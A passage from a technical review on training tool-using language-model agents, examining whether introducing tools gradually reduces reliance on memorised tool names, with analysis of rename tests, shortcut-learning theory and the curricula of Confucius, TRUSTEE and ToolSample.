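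WebShop is an exception in the opposite direction, with only two functions in both benchmarks but large losses. In AgentBench's version, the three AgentLM models lost 49 to 57 points, far more than any model lost in SciWorld. Having few functions therefore does not protect an agent from a large drop in score.

The two versions of WebShop offer some support for the other half of the hypothesis. The average loss was 53 points in AgentBench, which provides 351 WebShop trajectories, and about 10 points in AgentGym, which provides 3,930. Both versions have the same number of functions, so more data was associated with less dependence when that number was fixed. But the AgentGym models are also much newer, and the two tests used different synonyms.

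The DataBase results differ sharply between models. AgentLM-70b's score fell from 42 to 2 with synonyms and to 13.3 with meaningless tokens, while AgentLM-14b's hardly changed and AgentLM-7b's improved. All three trained on the same trajectories with the same two functions, so neither the number of functions nor the amount of data can explain why only the largest model's score fell sharply. The spread is similar on AgentGym's WebShop, where Gemma 3 4B lost 23 points and Qwen3-8B lost about four.

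Gu and colleagues describe a failure in DataBase in which an agent had to find out how many medals the United States had won. Without running a query, it replied "Total", a column heading, and then invented further questions and answered them. This doesn't look like the result of memorising a name. The renaming may have disturbed the agent's general grasp of the task format, and fewer tools would not obviously prevent that.

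SQLGym, the strongest example of a loose environment, is also less reassuring than its scores suggest. After fine-tuning on 3,000 examples of a single function, Qwen3-8B used that function's old name much more often. Its legacy calls per task rose from 0.01 to 2.31 with synonyms and from 0.81 to 9.56 with tokens. Its score barely moved because it was already low, at 12%. The paper describes SQLGym's action space inconsistently. The appendix on legacy calls lists the environment, under its dataset's name, BIRD, among those with "large and diverse action spaces", while the appendix on loose training lists one function.

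Across the six AgentBench environments, AgentLM models tended to lose less where there were more functions, the opposite of what we would expect if the number of tools explained the dependence. The rank correlation between the number of functions and the average drop is −0.76. KnowledgeGraph has the most functions, with seven, and the models lost about seven points there. But these counts include only the names that the test replaces. In AgentBench's ALFWorld, they cover the two output labels but not the household commands. Using the 13 household commands from AgentGym's version instead changes the correlation to −0.2. Recounting one environment changes the correlation too much for it to support a conclusion either way.

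### Other differences between the environments

Task length explains the AgentGym results at least as well as the number of functions does. Its rank correlation with the drop is 0.65, compared with 0.42 for the number of functions. The two effects are hard to separate because environments with more functions also tend to have longer tasks (a correlation of 0.84). When length is held constant, the correlation between the number of functions and the drop becomes slightly negative, at about −0.3. Ten environments are too few to draw much from that negative value, but the results do not show an effect of tool count beyond the effect of length.

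Longer tasks can produce larger drops even if the agent is no more dependent on the old names. Suppose that at every step an agent has a 5% chance of using an old name and never recovering. It would complete 77% of five-step tasks but only 36% of 20-step tasks. Real agents sometimes recover, but each mistake still uses up a round. Gu and colleagues make a similar point about SQLGym, where one answer usually decides the task, so mistakes have little room to accumulate.

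Low scores also make dependence harder to detect. The three smallest drops were in MAZE, Wordle and SQLGym, where the fine-tuned models averaged 15% or less with the original names. These environments have four, one and one functions respectively, so they account for much of the apparent advantage of small tool sets.

Four of the ten test sets are also small. Movie and Weather have 20 tasks each, and MAZE and Wordle have 25 each. For an agent with a true success rate of 50%, the standard error on 20 tasks is about 11 points. Averaging over four models and two sets of new names reduces the noise, but all the models attempt the same few tasks, so an unusual task affects every score.

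The style of the commands may also matter. Agents in SciWorld and ALFWorld write commands that read like English, such as "go to desk 1". In Weather and Movie they call functions with names like get_current_temp, and the fine-tuned models made almost no legacy calls there. An agent might copy a code-like name from the prompt but write an everyday verb from habit. MAZE doesn't fit this explanation, because its commands are ordinary English ("move up") and the models made no legacy calls there.

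Finally, each AgentGym model trained on all the environments together. These ten have 78 functions in total, counting each environment's functions separately. A model that did well in TextCraft had to learn all the SciWorld functions in the same run. If learning many tools at once were enough to cause shortcuts, the damage should appear in every environment. The damage may instead depend on the number of tools in each prompt, but then the remedy would be smaller candidate sets rather than staged introduction.

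Pooling also means that the agent practised some names in several environments. SciWorld and ALFWorld share six commands, including "go to", "open" and "examine", and these two environments together supply about two thirds of all recorded rounds. SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop have the most recorded rounds and also the largest drops, in the same order. Over all ten environments, the rank correlation between total rounds and the drop is 0.56. This is no more conclusive than the other correlations, but it suggests the reverse of the loose-training hypothesis, namely that an agent comes to depend on names because it has repeated them so often.

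### Why fewer tools do not change the reward

The equal-reward argument of Tajdini and colleagues is a more general reason to doubt that the number of tools is decisive. On a fixed interface, an agent that reads the tool descriptions and one that has memorised the names make the same calls once both have mastered the training tasks, so they earn the same reward.

This holds for any training schedule that keeps the names fixed. Let ℓ(R, z) be the loss of the reading agent on training example z, and ℓ(M, z) the loss of the memorising agent. Their outputs are the same, so the losses are equal for every z. A schedule chooses how much weight w_t(z) each example gets at each time t. The total difference between the two agents is therefore

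Σ_t Σ_z w_t(z) [ℓ(R, z) − ℓ(M, z)] = 0,

whatever the weights are. Holding back some tools until later sets some of the weights to zero for a while. Ordering examples by difficulty changes the weights in another way. Neither can make the sum favour the reading agent. Only examples on which the two agents behave differently can do that, such as a task in which a familiar tool has a new name.

By this argument, both agents score equally well on the training objective, but training could still be more likely to produce one than the other. Which one it produces depends on what the model learns first and most easily. Lv and colleagues found, for instance, that an agent trained by reinforcement learning grounded its choices in the tool descriptions better than one trained on trajectories. Both started from the same model and trained in the same simulated environment, so the number of tools cannot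 explain the difference. A staged schedule could conceivably have a similar effect.

Staging might favour agents that read tool descriptions over agents that memorise tool names, because a memorising agent has never seen a new tool's name, while a reading agent can use its description immediately. A ten-stage schedule gives the reading agent this advantage ten times, while ordinary training gives it only once, at the start. Perhaps an agent that repeatedly meets unfamiliar tools learns to read descriptions. But the advantage would not last long. In trajectory fine-tuning, the recorded calls contain the new name, so the model can memorise it from a handful of examples, and the two agents then earn equal rewards for the rest of the stage. Many short stages would therefore probably help more than a few long ones.

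### The limit of one tool

An agent needs tool descriptions least when it has only one tool, because it has nothing to choose between. A single tool is therefore not the ideal first stage, and fewer tools are not always better. With two or more tools, the agent must at least tell them apart, although familiar names are enough for that.

One suggestion is that developers split complex trajectories into exercises that each focus on one tool. If an exercise also removes the other tools from the prompt, the agent practises using a tool but never practises choosing it. Keeping the other tools in the prompt avoids this problem but makes the prompt longer and more complicated. Tajdini and colleagues deliberately made the choice harder by adding inferior near-copies of each tool, and their agents chose better as a result.

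A tool's description helps the agent choose between tools and also explains what arguments the tool takes. An agent with only one tool still has to fill in forecast(city, date) correctly, so practice with a single tool could teach it to read the description for the arguments. But if the argument format never changes either, the agent can memorise that too.

### Which rule a model learns first

Researchers have studied a simpler version of this problem in small neural networks. They distinguish a core feature, which determines the right answer, from a spurious feature, which accompanies it in most of the training data. For a tool-using agent, the tool's description corresponds to the core feature and its familiar name to the spurious one.

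In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) built an artificial task in which they could control both the core feature and the shortcut. Each input is a list of values, each +1 or −1. In a typical experiment, the core feature is the product of ten values, which is the right answer. The shortcut is the product of four others, which is simpler and gives the right answer 90% of the time. The network learned the shortcut first. Learning the core feature took longer when the shortcut was simpler or more reliable, and even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature delayed it.

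Their analysis also shows how much a shortcut slows learning. Let m be the share of training examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and suppose part of the network already makes the best possible use of the shortcut. The training signal for the core feature is then

4m(1 − m)

times as strong as it would be if the shortcut were useless. The reason is that the network already predicts most examples fairly confidently, so they produce only small corrections. At m = 0.5 the shortcut is no better than guessing and the factor is 1. At m = 0.1 it is 0.36, at m = 0.01 about 0.04, and at m = 0 there is no signal left.

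On a fixed interface, the familiar name is never wrong, so m is zero however many tools there are, even if they are introduced in stages. It rises when the interface changes so that the familiar name fails. The equal-reward argument leads to the same conclusion, but the analysis also implies that even rare exceptions can help. In the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly when the shortcut was right 99% of the time, although it took much longer.

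Later work strengthens the result for shortcuts that almost never fail. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a network that has to tell whether two values differ, while a third value usually indicates the answer. They proved that the shortcut grows exponentially fast at first and then suppresses the core feature, which is the comparison of the two values. If exceptions are rare enough, the network ends up almost always right when the shortcut works and almost always wrong when it fails, even with enough data to have learned the task had there been no shortcut. In a simplified model of a later phase, they found that the core feature grows at a rate of 2m(1 − m) log((1 − m)/m), where m is the share of exceptions. Reducing that share from 10% to 1% makes the growth about four times slower.

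Other studies report the same order of learning under different conditions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that networks learn the spurious feature faster early in training if it is common and strong enough. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), a network trained on coloured digits quickly learned to use colour, and the digit's shape became dominant only later.

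None of this work concerns language models with tools, and the comparison is limited because these networks began with no knowledge. A language model can usually follow a prompt before any fine-tuning, so it only has to keep its ability to read descriptions. This may explain why Qwen3-8B partly recovered in DataBase during later epochs even though its training never changed the names. The theory for m = 0 would not predict a recovery.

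The theory also leaves the effect of staging uncertain. With fewer tools, the model has fewer names to memorise, which makes the shortcut simpler and should slow the learning of the core feature. But it also has fewer functions to understand, which makes the core feature simpler too. The net effect depends on which of the two is simplified more, and nobody has measured that for tools.

### The case for more practice with each tool

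The best argument for the proposal is that practice teaches an agent things that don't depend on tool names. An agent that has crafted many items in TextCraft should have learned to collect the ingredients first, which is still necessary when "craft" is renamed "make". If staging gives the agent more practice with each tool before introducing the next, the agent may learn more of these things. The models kept part of their improvement in SciWorld after renaming.

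Some evidence suggests that the number of training tasks matters more than the number of tools, at least for accuracy. *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents* (2025) compares two reduced versions of a training set. One kept all the tools but only 25% of the tasks. The other kept only 25% of the tools but used them to generate 12,000 tasks, as many as in the full set. On the study's own test, removing tools lowered performance only slightly, while removing tasks lowered it considerably more. On ToolQA-Hard, a separate benchmark with 12 tools, training with fewer tools improved the score by 15%.

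This is a better comparison than the one between AgentGym environments, because the researchers deliberately changed the number of tools. It still does not test staging, since the smaller tool set never grew. The researchers also measured accuracy without renaming anything, so an agent could do well by memorising names.

Experiments on unfamiliar tools suggest that the number of tools does matter. *DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generated training tasks from 373 real tools and offered the agent between 15 and 50 of them at a time. It compared the resulting model with one trained on the same amount of data but with only a fixed pair of search and browsing tools. The second model did well on tasks like those in its training but poorly with new tools, and with some of them it did worse than before training. In another comparison, increasing variety helped more than increasing the quantity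 of data, even when the more varied dataset was a quarter of the size. *EnvFactory* (2026) also reports better results as the number of training environments rose from 50 to 85, though the gains became smaller.

A new tool is a harder test than a renamed one because the agent has to learn the tool's function as well as its name. But both tests require the agent to use the information in the prompt. If long practice with a few tools reliably taught agents to do this, the model trained on two tools should have done better with new ones.

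More practice may also have different effects at different stages. *GenTool* (2025) compares an agent's performance on a tool with the number of similar tools in its training data. Performance on tools from the training data improved steadily as related examples were added. For unseen tools, it first fell and then rose. *GenTool* suggests that memorising and generalising interact. If so, a small amount of extra practice could reduce performance on unseen tools before further practice improves it.

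More practice might also increase dependence for another reason. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can answer from information in its prompt or from what it has stored in its weights. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) reports that training on more classes of items made a small transformer rely more on the prompt and less on its weights. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) explains this by how often each item appears. According to that paper, a model memorises items it sees often, but learns to use the prompt when it sees many different items, each too rarely to memorise.

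If tools behave like these items, an agent should be more likely to read descriptions when it has many tools with little data for each, and to memorise names when it has practised a few tools heavily. This prediction is the opposite of the loose-training hypothesis. It would fit the Weather results, where the agents saw each function too rarely to form a habit, and the increase in legacy calls in SQLGym, where one model had thousands of examples of a single function. It does not explain why AgentGym's WebShop models, with far more data, lost less than AgentBench's.

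Practice could also have both effects at once. Qiu and colleagues found that their networks kept the shortcut after learning the core feature, and that largely separate groups of neurons handled each. An agent might likewise understand a tool well and still call it by its old name. Extra practice would then raise its scores with both the old and the new names without closing the gap between the two scores.

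The two accounts predict different results for a staged schedule, in which the tools introduced first usually get the most practice by the end of training. Renaming those tools should do the least harm if practice builds understanding that replaces the shortcut, but the most harm if repetition builds habits.

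## Schedules that gradually enlarge the set of tools

A developer who wants to enlarge an agent's set of tools gradually has to decide how many tools to start with, which to add next and when to add them. Two published systems, Confucius (2023) and TRUSTEE (2026), specify all three in detail. In both, early training prompts list only a few candidate tools and later ones list more. But neither system holds any tool back until a later stage, so the range of tools the agent trains on does not grow. Both teams report better accuracy, but neither tested its agent with renamed tools.

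### Confucius: adding tools that are harder to tell apart

Most training sets of the time listed only the tools that each task needed, while a deployed agent has to pick from a longer list. To close this gap, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Confucius*, fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small open model, in three stages:

1. In the warm-up stage, the prompt lists only the tools that the recorded answer uses.
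2. In the in-category stage, the prompt also lists tools drawn at random from the same category. A task that needs a route planner might now come with a tool for finding places, since both belong to map navigation.
3. In the cross-category stage, the extra tools come from a retriever, a separate model that compares the user's request with every tool and returns the closest matches. These are the tools the agent is most likely to confuse with the right ones.

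Let q be the user's request, y the recorded answer and T the tools that the answer uses. Let T_r be the added tools from the same category and T̃ the retrieved ones. The three stages minimise

- warm-up: −log P(y | q, T)
- in-category: −log P(y | q, T ∪ T_r)
- cross-category: −log P(y | q, T ∪ T̃)

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded answer. (The paper prints the second and third objectives without the logarithm, presumably by mistake.) The only difference between them is the list of tools in the prompt.

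The tools' names in y never change, so the equal-reward argument applies to all three stages. The last stage makes it harder to choose between tools, but their familiar names still work.

The training data cover 110 tools in ten categories. ChatGPT generated most of the 72,000 examples from a smaller handwritten set. Each example uses at least four tools, and the average example has 4.70 steps. If each step is one call, the average tool appears in about 3,100 calls, which gives a model many chances to memorise the tool's name.

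Gao and colleagues also adjusted the training data after each round. They looked for examples with recorded answers to which the model still assigned a low probability, and had ChatGPT write similar ones. Adding 20% more examples each round worked best. Scores began to fall at 30%, and the team suspects that the model was overfitting to a few specific tools.

### What the Confucius ablations measure

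Gao and colleagues tested the agent on two sets of 2,000 examples with ten tools, one using tools from the training data and the other using tools the agent had never seen. In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a method and measure how well the rest performs. The table gives scores out of 100 for tool selection, which compares the tools in the agent's answer with the correct ones, and for the correctness of the arguments.

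| Version | Tool selection, seen tools | Tool selection, unseen tools | Argument correctness, seen tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 88.61 | 59.79 | 77.72 |
| Without warm-up | 86.11 | 57.30 | 70.16 |
| Without in-category stage | 85.73 | 57.23 | 70.21 |
| Without cross-category stage | 83.49 | 53.51 | 63.73 |
| Without targeted new examples | 83.52 | 54.72 | 67.46 |

Removing the last and hardest stage lowers tool-selection scores the most, by 5.12 points on seen tools and 6.28 on unseen ones. Removing either of the other two stages lowers them by about 2.5 points.

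These results do not show that the order of the stages matters, because removing a stage also removes the practice it provides. The test prompts list the ten tools that the retriever ranks highest, and only the last stage trains on such lists. An agent trained without that stage first sees them in the test. Unless the researchers lengthened the remaining stages, it also had less training overall. To isolate the effect of order, they would have to train a second agent on the same prompts from all three stages, shuffled together.

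The last stage also seems to do more than teach the agent to choose tools, since removing it lowers argument correctness by 13.99 points, almost three times the loss in tool selection. Some of this drop must come from choosing the wrong tool, which usually makes the arguments wrong too. The rest may simply come from less practice with realistic prompts.

Scores are much lower on unseen tools than on seen ones, but ChatGPT, which the team did not fine-tune, also fell from 83.62 to 57.65. The unseen set is therefore probably harder for any model, and the gap does not measure interface dependence. Fine-tuning raised LLaMA-7B's tool-selection score on unseen tools by 42 points, from 17.39, so the agent must have learned something that carries over to new tools. Most of that gain remains when any one training stage is removed.

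An agent can do well on unseen tools and still fail when familiar tools are renamed. It is most likely to write an old tool name when the task is familiar, as one agent did in the renamed shop of Gu and colleagues. Tests on unseen tools can miss this error because a new tool usually comes with a new kind of task, for which the agent has no habitual call. Confucius does not include a rename test.

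### TRUSTEE: letting the reward set the pace

In TRUSTEE (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*), the agent's success determines when the tasks become harder. The agent is trained by reinforcement learning with a second language model, Qwen3-8B, which generates the tasks, simulates the user and the tools' responses, and grades the result. The simulator needs only the tools' names and parameters, so the tools do not have to work. The tools come from ToolBench, a collection of real web services in 49 categories.

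The grader gives each attempt a reward of 1, 0 or −1. After each training step, the average reward r̄ changes a single difficulty level D:

- if r̄ > 0.5, D rises by 3
- if r̄ < 0, D falls by 3
- otherwise D stays the same

A step consists of 16 tasks with eight attempts at each, which gives 128 rewards. Suppose 80 attempts earn 1, 32 earn 0 and 16 earn −1. The average is (80 − 16)/128 = 0.5, which is not above the threshold, so the level does not change. One more success in place of a 0 would put the average above the threshold and raise the level.

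The level runs from about 1 to 100 and controls several features of the task at once:

| Feature | Easiest | Hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Tools in the prompt | 1 | 10 |
| Expected tool calls | 1 | 3 |
| Maximum user messages | 1 | 3 |
| General instructions to the agent | several paragraphs | "You are a helpful assistant." |
| Simulated user | an expert with a clear request | a novice with a vague request |
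| Conditions for full reward | the agent does what the user wanted | it also uses the expected tools correctly, invents nothing, makes no needless calls and works efficiently |

To set each feature, the software converts the level to that feature's own scale. The paper spells out the conversion for the user's expertise, which is 0.02 × D rounded down. A result of 0 means an expert, 1 a beginner and 2 a novice. Four steps starting from level 46 might go as follows:

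| Average reward | New level | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 49 | expert |
| 0.55 | 52 | beginner |
| 0.31 | 52 | beginner |
| −0.04 | 49 | expert |

If the number of tools rises evenly over the same range, the prompt gains one tool about every eleven levels, or about every four increases.

Tang and colleagues found that tasks became too uniform when they all followed the current difficulty level exactly. For example, detailed instructions always came with an expert user. The team therefore gave each task a 50% chance of drawing its number of tools, and most of its other features, at random from the range allowed at the current level, so easy tasks still appear after the level rises.

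The rule for lowering the level may rarely apply. When Tang and colleagues checked the grader against a stricter scoring program, it gave correct attempts an average reward of 0.93 and incorrect ones −0.08, far above −1. With these averages, if a share p of attempts is correct, the expected reward is

0.93p − 0.08(1 − p) = 1.01p − 0.08.

This exceeds 0.5 when more than about 57% of attempts are correct, but falls below 0 only when fewer than about 8% are. An agent that failed nine out of ten tasks would therefore stay at its current level. The check used another team's dataset, so the figures for TRUSTEE's own tasks could differ. In the published run, the level rose smoothly and reached its maximum about halfway through the 200 steps.

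The schedule limits how many tools appear in one prompt but not which ones, so a tool can appear at any point in training. Most tools probably appear rarely. The whole run has 200 × 16 = 3,200 tasks with at most ten tools each, which allows at most 32,000 tool appearances. ToolBench contains more than 16,000 interfaces, so if most of them passed the researchers' quality filter, the average tool appeared in two tasks at most.

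### What the TRUSTEE ablations measure

Tang and colleagues ran their ablations on an agent based on Qwen3-8B and measured its accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark with its own tools. In each "fixed" row of the table below, they held the named features at their hardest setting throughout training. In the last four rows, they kept the full schedule but changed one of its settings.

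| Version | Single-turn, "Non-Live" | Single-turn, "Live" | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before this training | 87.77 | 80.31 | 39.88 |
| Full method | 89.65 | 82.16 | 46.38 |
| All features fixed (no curriculum) | 88.25 | 79.64 | 41.50 |
| No random mixing of easier tasks | 88.31 | 80.98 | 44.50 |
| Tools and expected calls fixed | 87.31 | 78.46 | 27.38 |
| Conversation length fixed | 87.85 | 81.79 | 41.75 |
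| General instructions fixed | 87.56 | 80.46 | 40.75 |
| User fixed | 87.54 | 79.57 | 32.75 |
| Grading conditions fixed | 88.42 | 81.05 | 43.12 |
| Up to 20 tools instead of 10 | 87.63 | 80.46 | 41.25 |
| Up to 5 tools instead of 10 | 87.35 | 79.79 | 40.25 |
| Level changes by 10 instead of 3 | 88.06 | 79.42 | 38.75 |
| Level changes by 1 instead of 3 | 89.58 | 81.42 | 43.62 |

The comparison between the full method and the version without a curriculum is better evidence than anything in Confucius, because both agents train for the same number of steps and only the difficulty of the tasks differs. The curriculum adds 4.88 points on multi-turn tasks and 1.4 and 2.5 points on the single-turn ones. The multi-turn score without the curriculum, 41.50, falls just below the published 95% interval for the full method, 42.94 to 49.84. But that interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice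 of test questions. Tang and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat their training runs, and a second run of either version might give a noticeably different score.

In the row where the agent has ten tools from the start, the multi-turn score is 27.38, which is 19 points below the full method and well below the model's score before training. The version without any curriculum also starts with ten tools, but it scores 41.50. Starting with many tools therefore cannot be enough to cause the collapse, and the low score does not show that agents need to start with few.

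The cause may instead be a mismatch between features. Fixing the "tools" feature also fixes the number of expected calls at three. Early in training, the conversation limit still allows only one round of tool use, so an agent that needs the result of one call to make the next cannot finish. Without a curriculum, the limit is also at its maximum, so the tasks are hard but possible. This explanation is a guess, and the cause could also be an unlucky training run. An experiment that changed the number of tools but not the number of expected calls could test the mismatch explanation.

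The four rows on curriculum speed are also hard to reconcile with a simple benefit from gradual change. The multi-turn scores are 43.62 for the slowest curriculum, 46.38 for the intermediate one, 38.75 for the fastest and 41.50 for no curriculum, so the fastest curriculum did worse than none. Either the effect of speed is irregular or single runs differ by several points by chance. If single runs do vary that much, some of the smaller differences in the table mean little.

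Raising or lowering the maximum number of tools reduces the score. Tang and colleagues conclude that too many tools confuse the agent and too few do not prepare it for complex tasks. The result does not support the idea that fewer tools are always better, even for accuracy. The maximum also affects the pace, since a schedule that ends at 20 tools has to add them twice as fast.

These ablations all started from a model that already scored 87.77 on one of the tests. Tang and colleagues also trained the base version of Qwen3-8B, which has had no instruction training, and raised its score on the same test from 8.38 to 83.92. A gradual start might matter more for a model with such a low initial score, but they did not repeat the ablations on the base model.

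### Building a schedule that holds tools back

Confucius and TRUSTEE include techniques useful for staged tool introduction in the strict sense, such as grouping tools by category and using the agent's success to decide when to move on, but each needs some changes.

Introducing tools gradually limits which tasks the agent can practise, because tasks often need several tools and all of them must be available. Suppose a dataset has 110 tools, as Confucius does, and each task uses four of them at random. When the developer has introduced half of the tools, only about 6% of the tasks are possible (roughly 0.5⁴). Tools in real tasks are related, so introducing a whole category at once would make more tasks possible. Even so, early stages would contain few of the longer tasks unless the developer split them into shorter ones.

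TRUSTEE decides when to move on by averaging the reward over all tasks, which is reasonable when every task has the same difficulty level. With staged tools, this average could hide a complete failure to learn the new ones. If the latest tools appear in a tenth of the tasks, an agent that fails all of these and succeeds at everything else has an average reward of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the rule would then add still more tools. A developer could avoid this by averaging only over tasks that use the latest tools.

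Trajectory fine-tuning has no reward to average, but the developer could move to a larger set of tools when the model assigns a high enough probability to recorded answers it has not trained on. This is close to how Confucius identifies examples that need more practice. But memorising the tools' names raises this probability as much as understanding the tools does. A rule that required the model to succeed when the tools are temporarily renamed would better serve the schedule's purpose.

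The stages should not be too long, since *ToolAnchor* (2026) reports that an agent whose training has converged tends to underuse tools added afterwards.

A developer can also make training gradual without limiting the tools. One way is to order the examples by difficulty, as *MATCH* (2026) does. Another is to correct the agent's choices at first and withdraw this help later. *Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning for Explainable Image Forgery Detection* (2026) describes an agent that looks for signs of tampering in images and has 22 tools throughout training. When the agent chooses one of the tools for low-level artifacts, the training software may replace it with a better one. At high levels of help, the replacement is one of the best tools for the task, and at medium levels it is one ranked fourth to seventh. At low levels, the agent's own choice stands. The accuracy of the agent's tool choices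 rose from 41.8% to 72.0% over training.

In reinforcement learning, an agent that almost always picks poor tools rarely earns a reward to learn from. This approach addresses that problem by having software replace the agent's choice with a better tool's name in the agent's own output, then reward the successful attempts. Its effect on interface dependence is unknown. The training could teach the agent what the tool is good for, but it also gives the agent direct practice in producing the name.

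### Training with many tools from the start

Other recent systems use large or varied sets of tools without increasing them gradually. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTool*, collected 1,346 tools for writing code, searching and handling images. They used the same 460 tools as the candidates for every training example and kept the other 886 for testing. Their appendix states that a changing set of tools "is not required during training" for the agent to learn to choose among new ones. (One sentence in the main text mentions the full library in "the final training stage", but this appears to mean testing.)

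Their reason has to do with how the agent makes its choice. Instead of writing a tool's name, it writes a justification and then produces a vector e′. The software has already turned each tool's name and description into a vector e_k, and it selects tool k with a probability proportional to

exp(−γ‖e′ − e_k‖²),

where γ is a positive constant. The closer a tool's vector is to e′, the more likely the software is to select it. A new tool needs only a vector of its own, and the agent never has to write its name.

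The agent scored 43.8 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, when it had only the 886 unseen tools, compared with 45.1 when it had all the tools. This might come close to a rename test if many of the 886 do the same job as tools from training, as a second search engine would. Zou and colleagues did not match tools by function, so there is no way to tell how many do.

The result shows that an agent can learn to use new tools without staged training. Zou and colleagues did not train a version with a growing set of tools, so the result does not show whether staging would help. It also may not apply to ordinary agents. The agent in this study never writes a tool's name, so it cannot make the usual kind of legacy call, though it could still favour a familiar tool by producing a vector close to the old one.

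The company Reflection also used large candidate sets to train its open-weight model Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the tasks for general tool use cover 1,107 tools and offer an average of 61.9 per task. This is far fewer than AutoTool's 460, but six times the number in TRUSTEE's hardest tasks. Reflection's account of this training does not mention a gradual increase in the number of tools.

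Beam varies how the tools appear. In half of its reinforcement learning, the prompt contains the full description of every tool. In the other half, it contains only three "meta-tools". One lists the available tools, with a line for each, another returns a tool's full description, and the third calls the tool. This keeps the prompt short but lets the agent use all of the tools. The second format could also provide a simple measure of whether an agent reads descriptions, because an agent that calls a tool without first requesting its description must be relying on the short listing or on memory.

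In *IACM-RL*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) give each training example its own candidate set, drawn from 1,896 tools. They write that this forces the model to read the tools' specifications instead of memorising names. The sets have a mean of about 12 tools and a maximum of 40, and the median is 6 for longer conversations and 8 for single steps.

Changing the subset prevents some shortcuts, such as relying on a tool's position in the list. But it does not force the agent to read the tool descriptions, because a memorised name works in any subset that contains the tool, as long as the name keeps its meaning. The number of tools is a better reason to expect less memorisation, because the agent gets less practice with the average tool when there are 1,896 than when there are 20. Zhu and colleagues report that their agent generalised well to conversations with 244 tools it had not seen in training,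 but they did not rename familiar tools.

Some recent work still uses small candidate sets. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026), the model writes its own tools and then practises with one relevant tool and up to two distractors. According to the paper, the model has to read the specifications because it cannot succeed by choosing at random. But even with three tools, a random choice is right a third of the time, and because the distractors come from other categories, an informative name may be enough to identify the right tool.

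The following table compares the main systems. Their candidate sets range from 1 to 460 tools, and none of the systems was tested with renamed tools.

| System | Tools in training | Tools available per task | Gradual change | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confucius | 110 | the needed tools, then others as well | harder distractors in later stages | accuracy on seen and unseen tools |
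| TRUSTEE | a repository based on ToolBench | 1 to 10 | rises with average reward | accuracy on benchmarks with their own tools |
| Image-forgery agent | 22 | 22 | corrections to tool choice, later withdrawn | accuracy of tool choice |
| AutoTool | 460 | 460 | none | accuracy, including with unseen tools only |
| Beam | 1,107 | 61.9 on average | none described | accuracy on general benchmarks |
| IACM-RL | 1,896 | about 12 on average, at most 40 | none described | accuracy on seen and unseen tools |

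### The missing rename test

No published study appears to have applied a rename test after a schedule that gradually enlarges the set of tools. In the closest work, Tajdini and colleagues renamed an agent's actions after training meant to reduce its dependence on the interface, but that training varied the interface and did not introduce tools in stages.

Some existing measures could record part of the effect. Zhu and colleagues count calls to tools that are not in the agent's list, which would include calls to the old names if someone renamed the tools. But they report these and repeated calls as one combined rate, so a researcher would have to separate the two.

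TRUSTEE would be a poor choice for the first experiment, even though its code is public and its schedule is more sophisticated. If the average tool appears in only one or two tasks, the agent has little chance to learn to depend on any name, so it might pass a rename test with or without the curriculum. Confucius repeats each of its 110 tool names about 3,100 times on average, so comparing its three stages with the same prompts in random order would be much more likely to reveal any effect of staging on interface dependence.

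## Schedules that order training examples by difficulty

Confucius and TRUSTEE change how many tools the agent sees in its prompts. ToolSample, MATCH and ToolsRL keep the tools the same and change which examples the agent trains on or what earns a reward. All three improved accuracy, but none of the three papers tests an agent on renamed tools. Controlled studies disagree about whether the order of examples has much effect even on accuracy.

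### How an agent runs out of useful examples

All three systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent attempts the same task several times and learns from the differences between the attempts. If attempt j earns reward r_j, its advantage is

A_j = (r_j − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ is the average reward of the group and σ is the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, none is better than the average and the agent learns nothing from the task.

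Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, found that up to 80% of tasks in tool-use training gave no learning signal. If the agent solved a task on every attempt in one epoch, it usually did so again in the next. The researchers skipped such tasks for a while and updated the model only on the attempts whose rewards differed most. Training then reached similar accuracy 1.7 times as fast on single requests and 2.6 times as fast on longer conversations.

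Choosing examples by difficulty can therefore help simply because it wastes less computation, whether or not easy examples come first. This benefit doesn't apply to trajectory fine-tuning, which has no group of attempts to compare.

### ToolSample: choosing examples and shifting the reward

*ToolSample* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines a rule for choosing examples with a schedule for the reward. Both build on ToolRL, an earlier method that scores a response on its format, tool names, argument names and argument values. The total reward runs from −3 to 4.

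For each example, the rule uses the mean reward of the current attempts, the variance of those rewards, and the variance of the mean over all epochs so far. It needs both the mean and the variance of the current rewards because, with a four-part score, two examples can have the same mean and very different variances. If a reward were only right or wrong, the mean would determine the variance.

| Mean reward | The two variances | Weight |
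|---|---|---|
| 4 (the maximum) | any | 0 |
| 0.5 to 4 | both above 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 4 | at least one below 0.1 | 0.5 |
| below 0.5 | at least one above 0.1 | 1 |
| below 0.5 | both below 0.1 | 0 |

The rule drops examples that the agent has mastered and examples on which it fails in the same way every time. The paper calls the weights sampling ratios, but its algorithm multiplies the advantages by them, so an example with a weight of 0.5 counts half as much in the update.

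The rule takes effect only after the average reward has exceeded 1.0 for seven batches in a row. Early in training, formatting errors keep most rewards low, so the rule would discard most of the data. Without this warm-up, the agent scored 47.34 on BFCL V3, a version of the function-calling benchmark that TRUSTEE's developers also used, slightly below the untrained model's 47.68.

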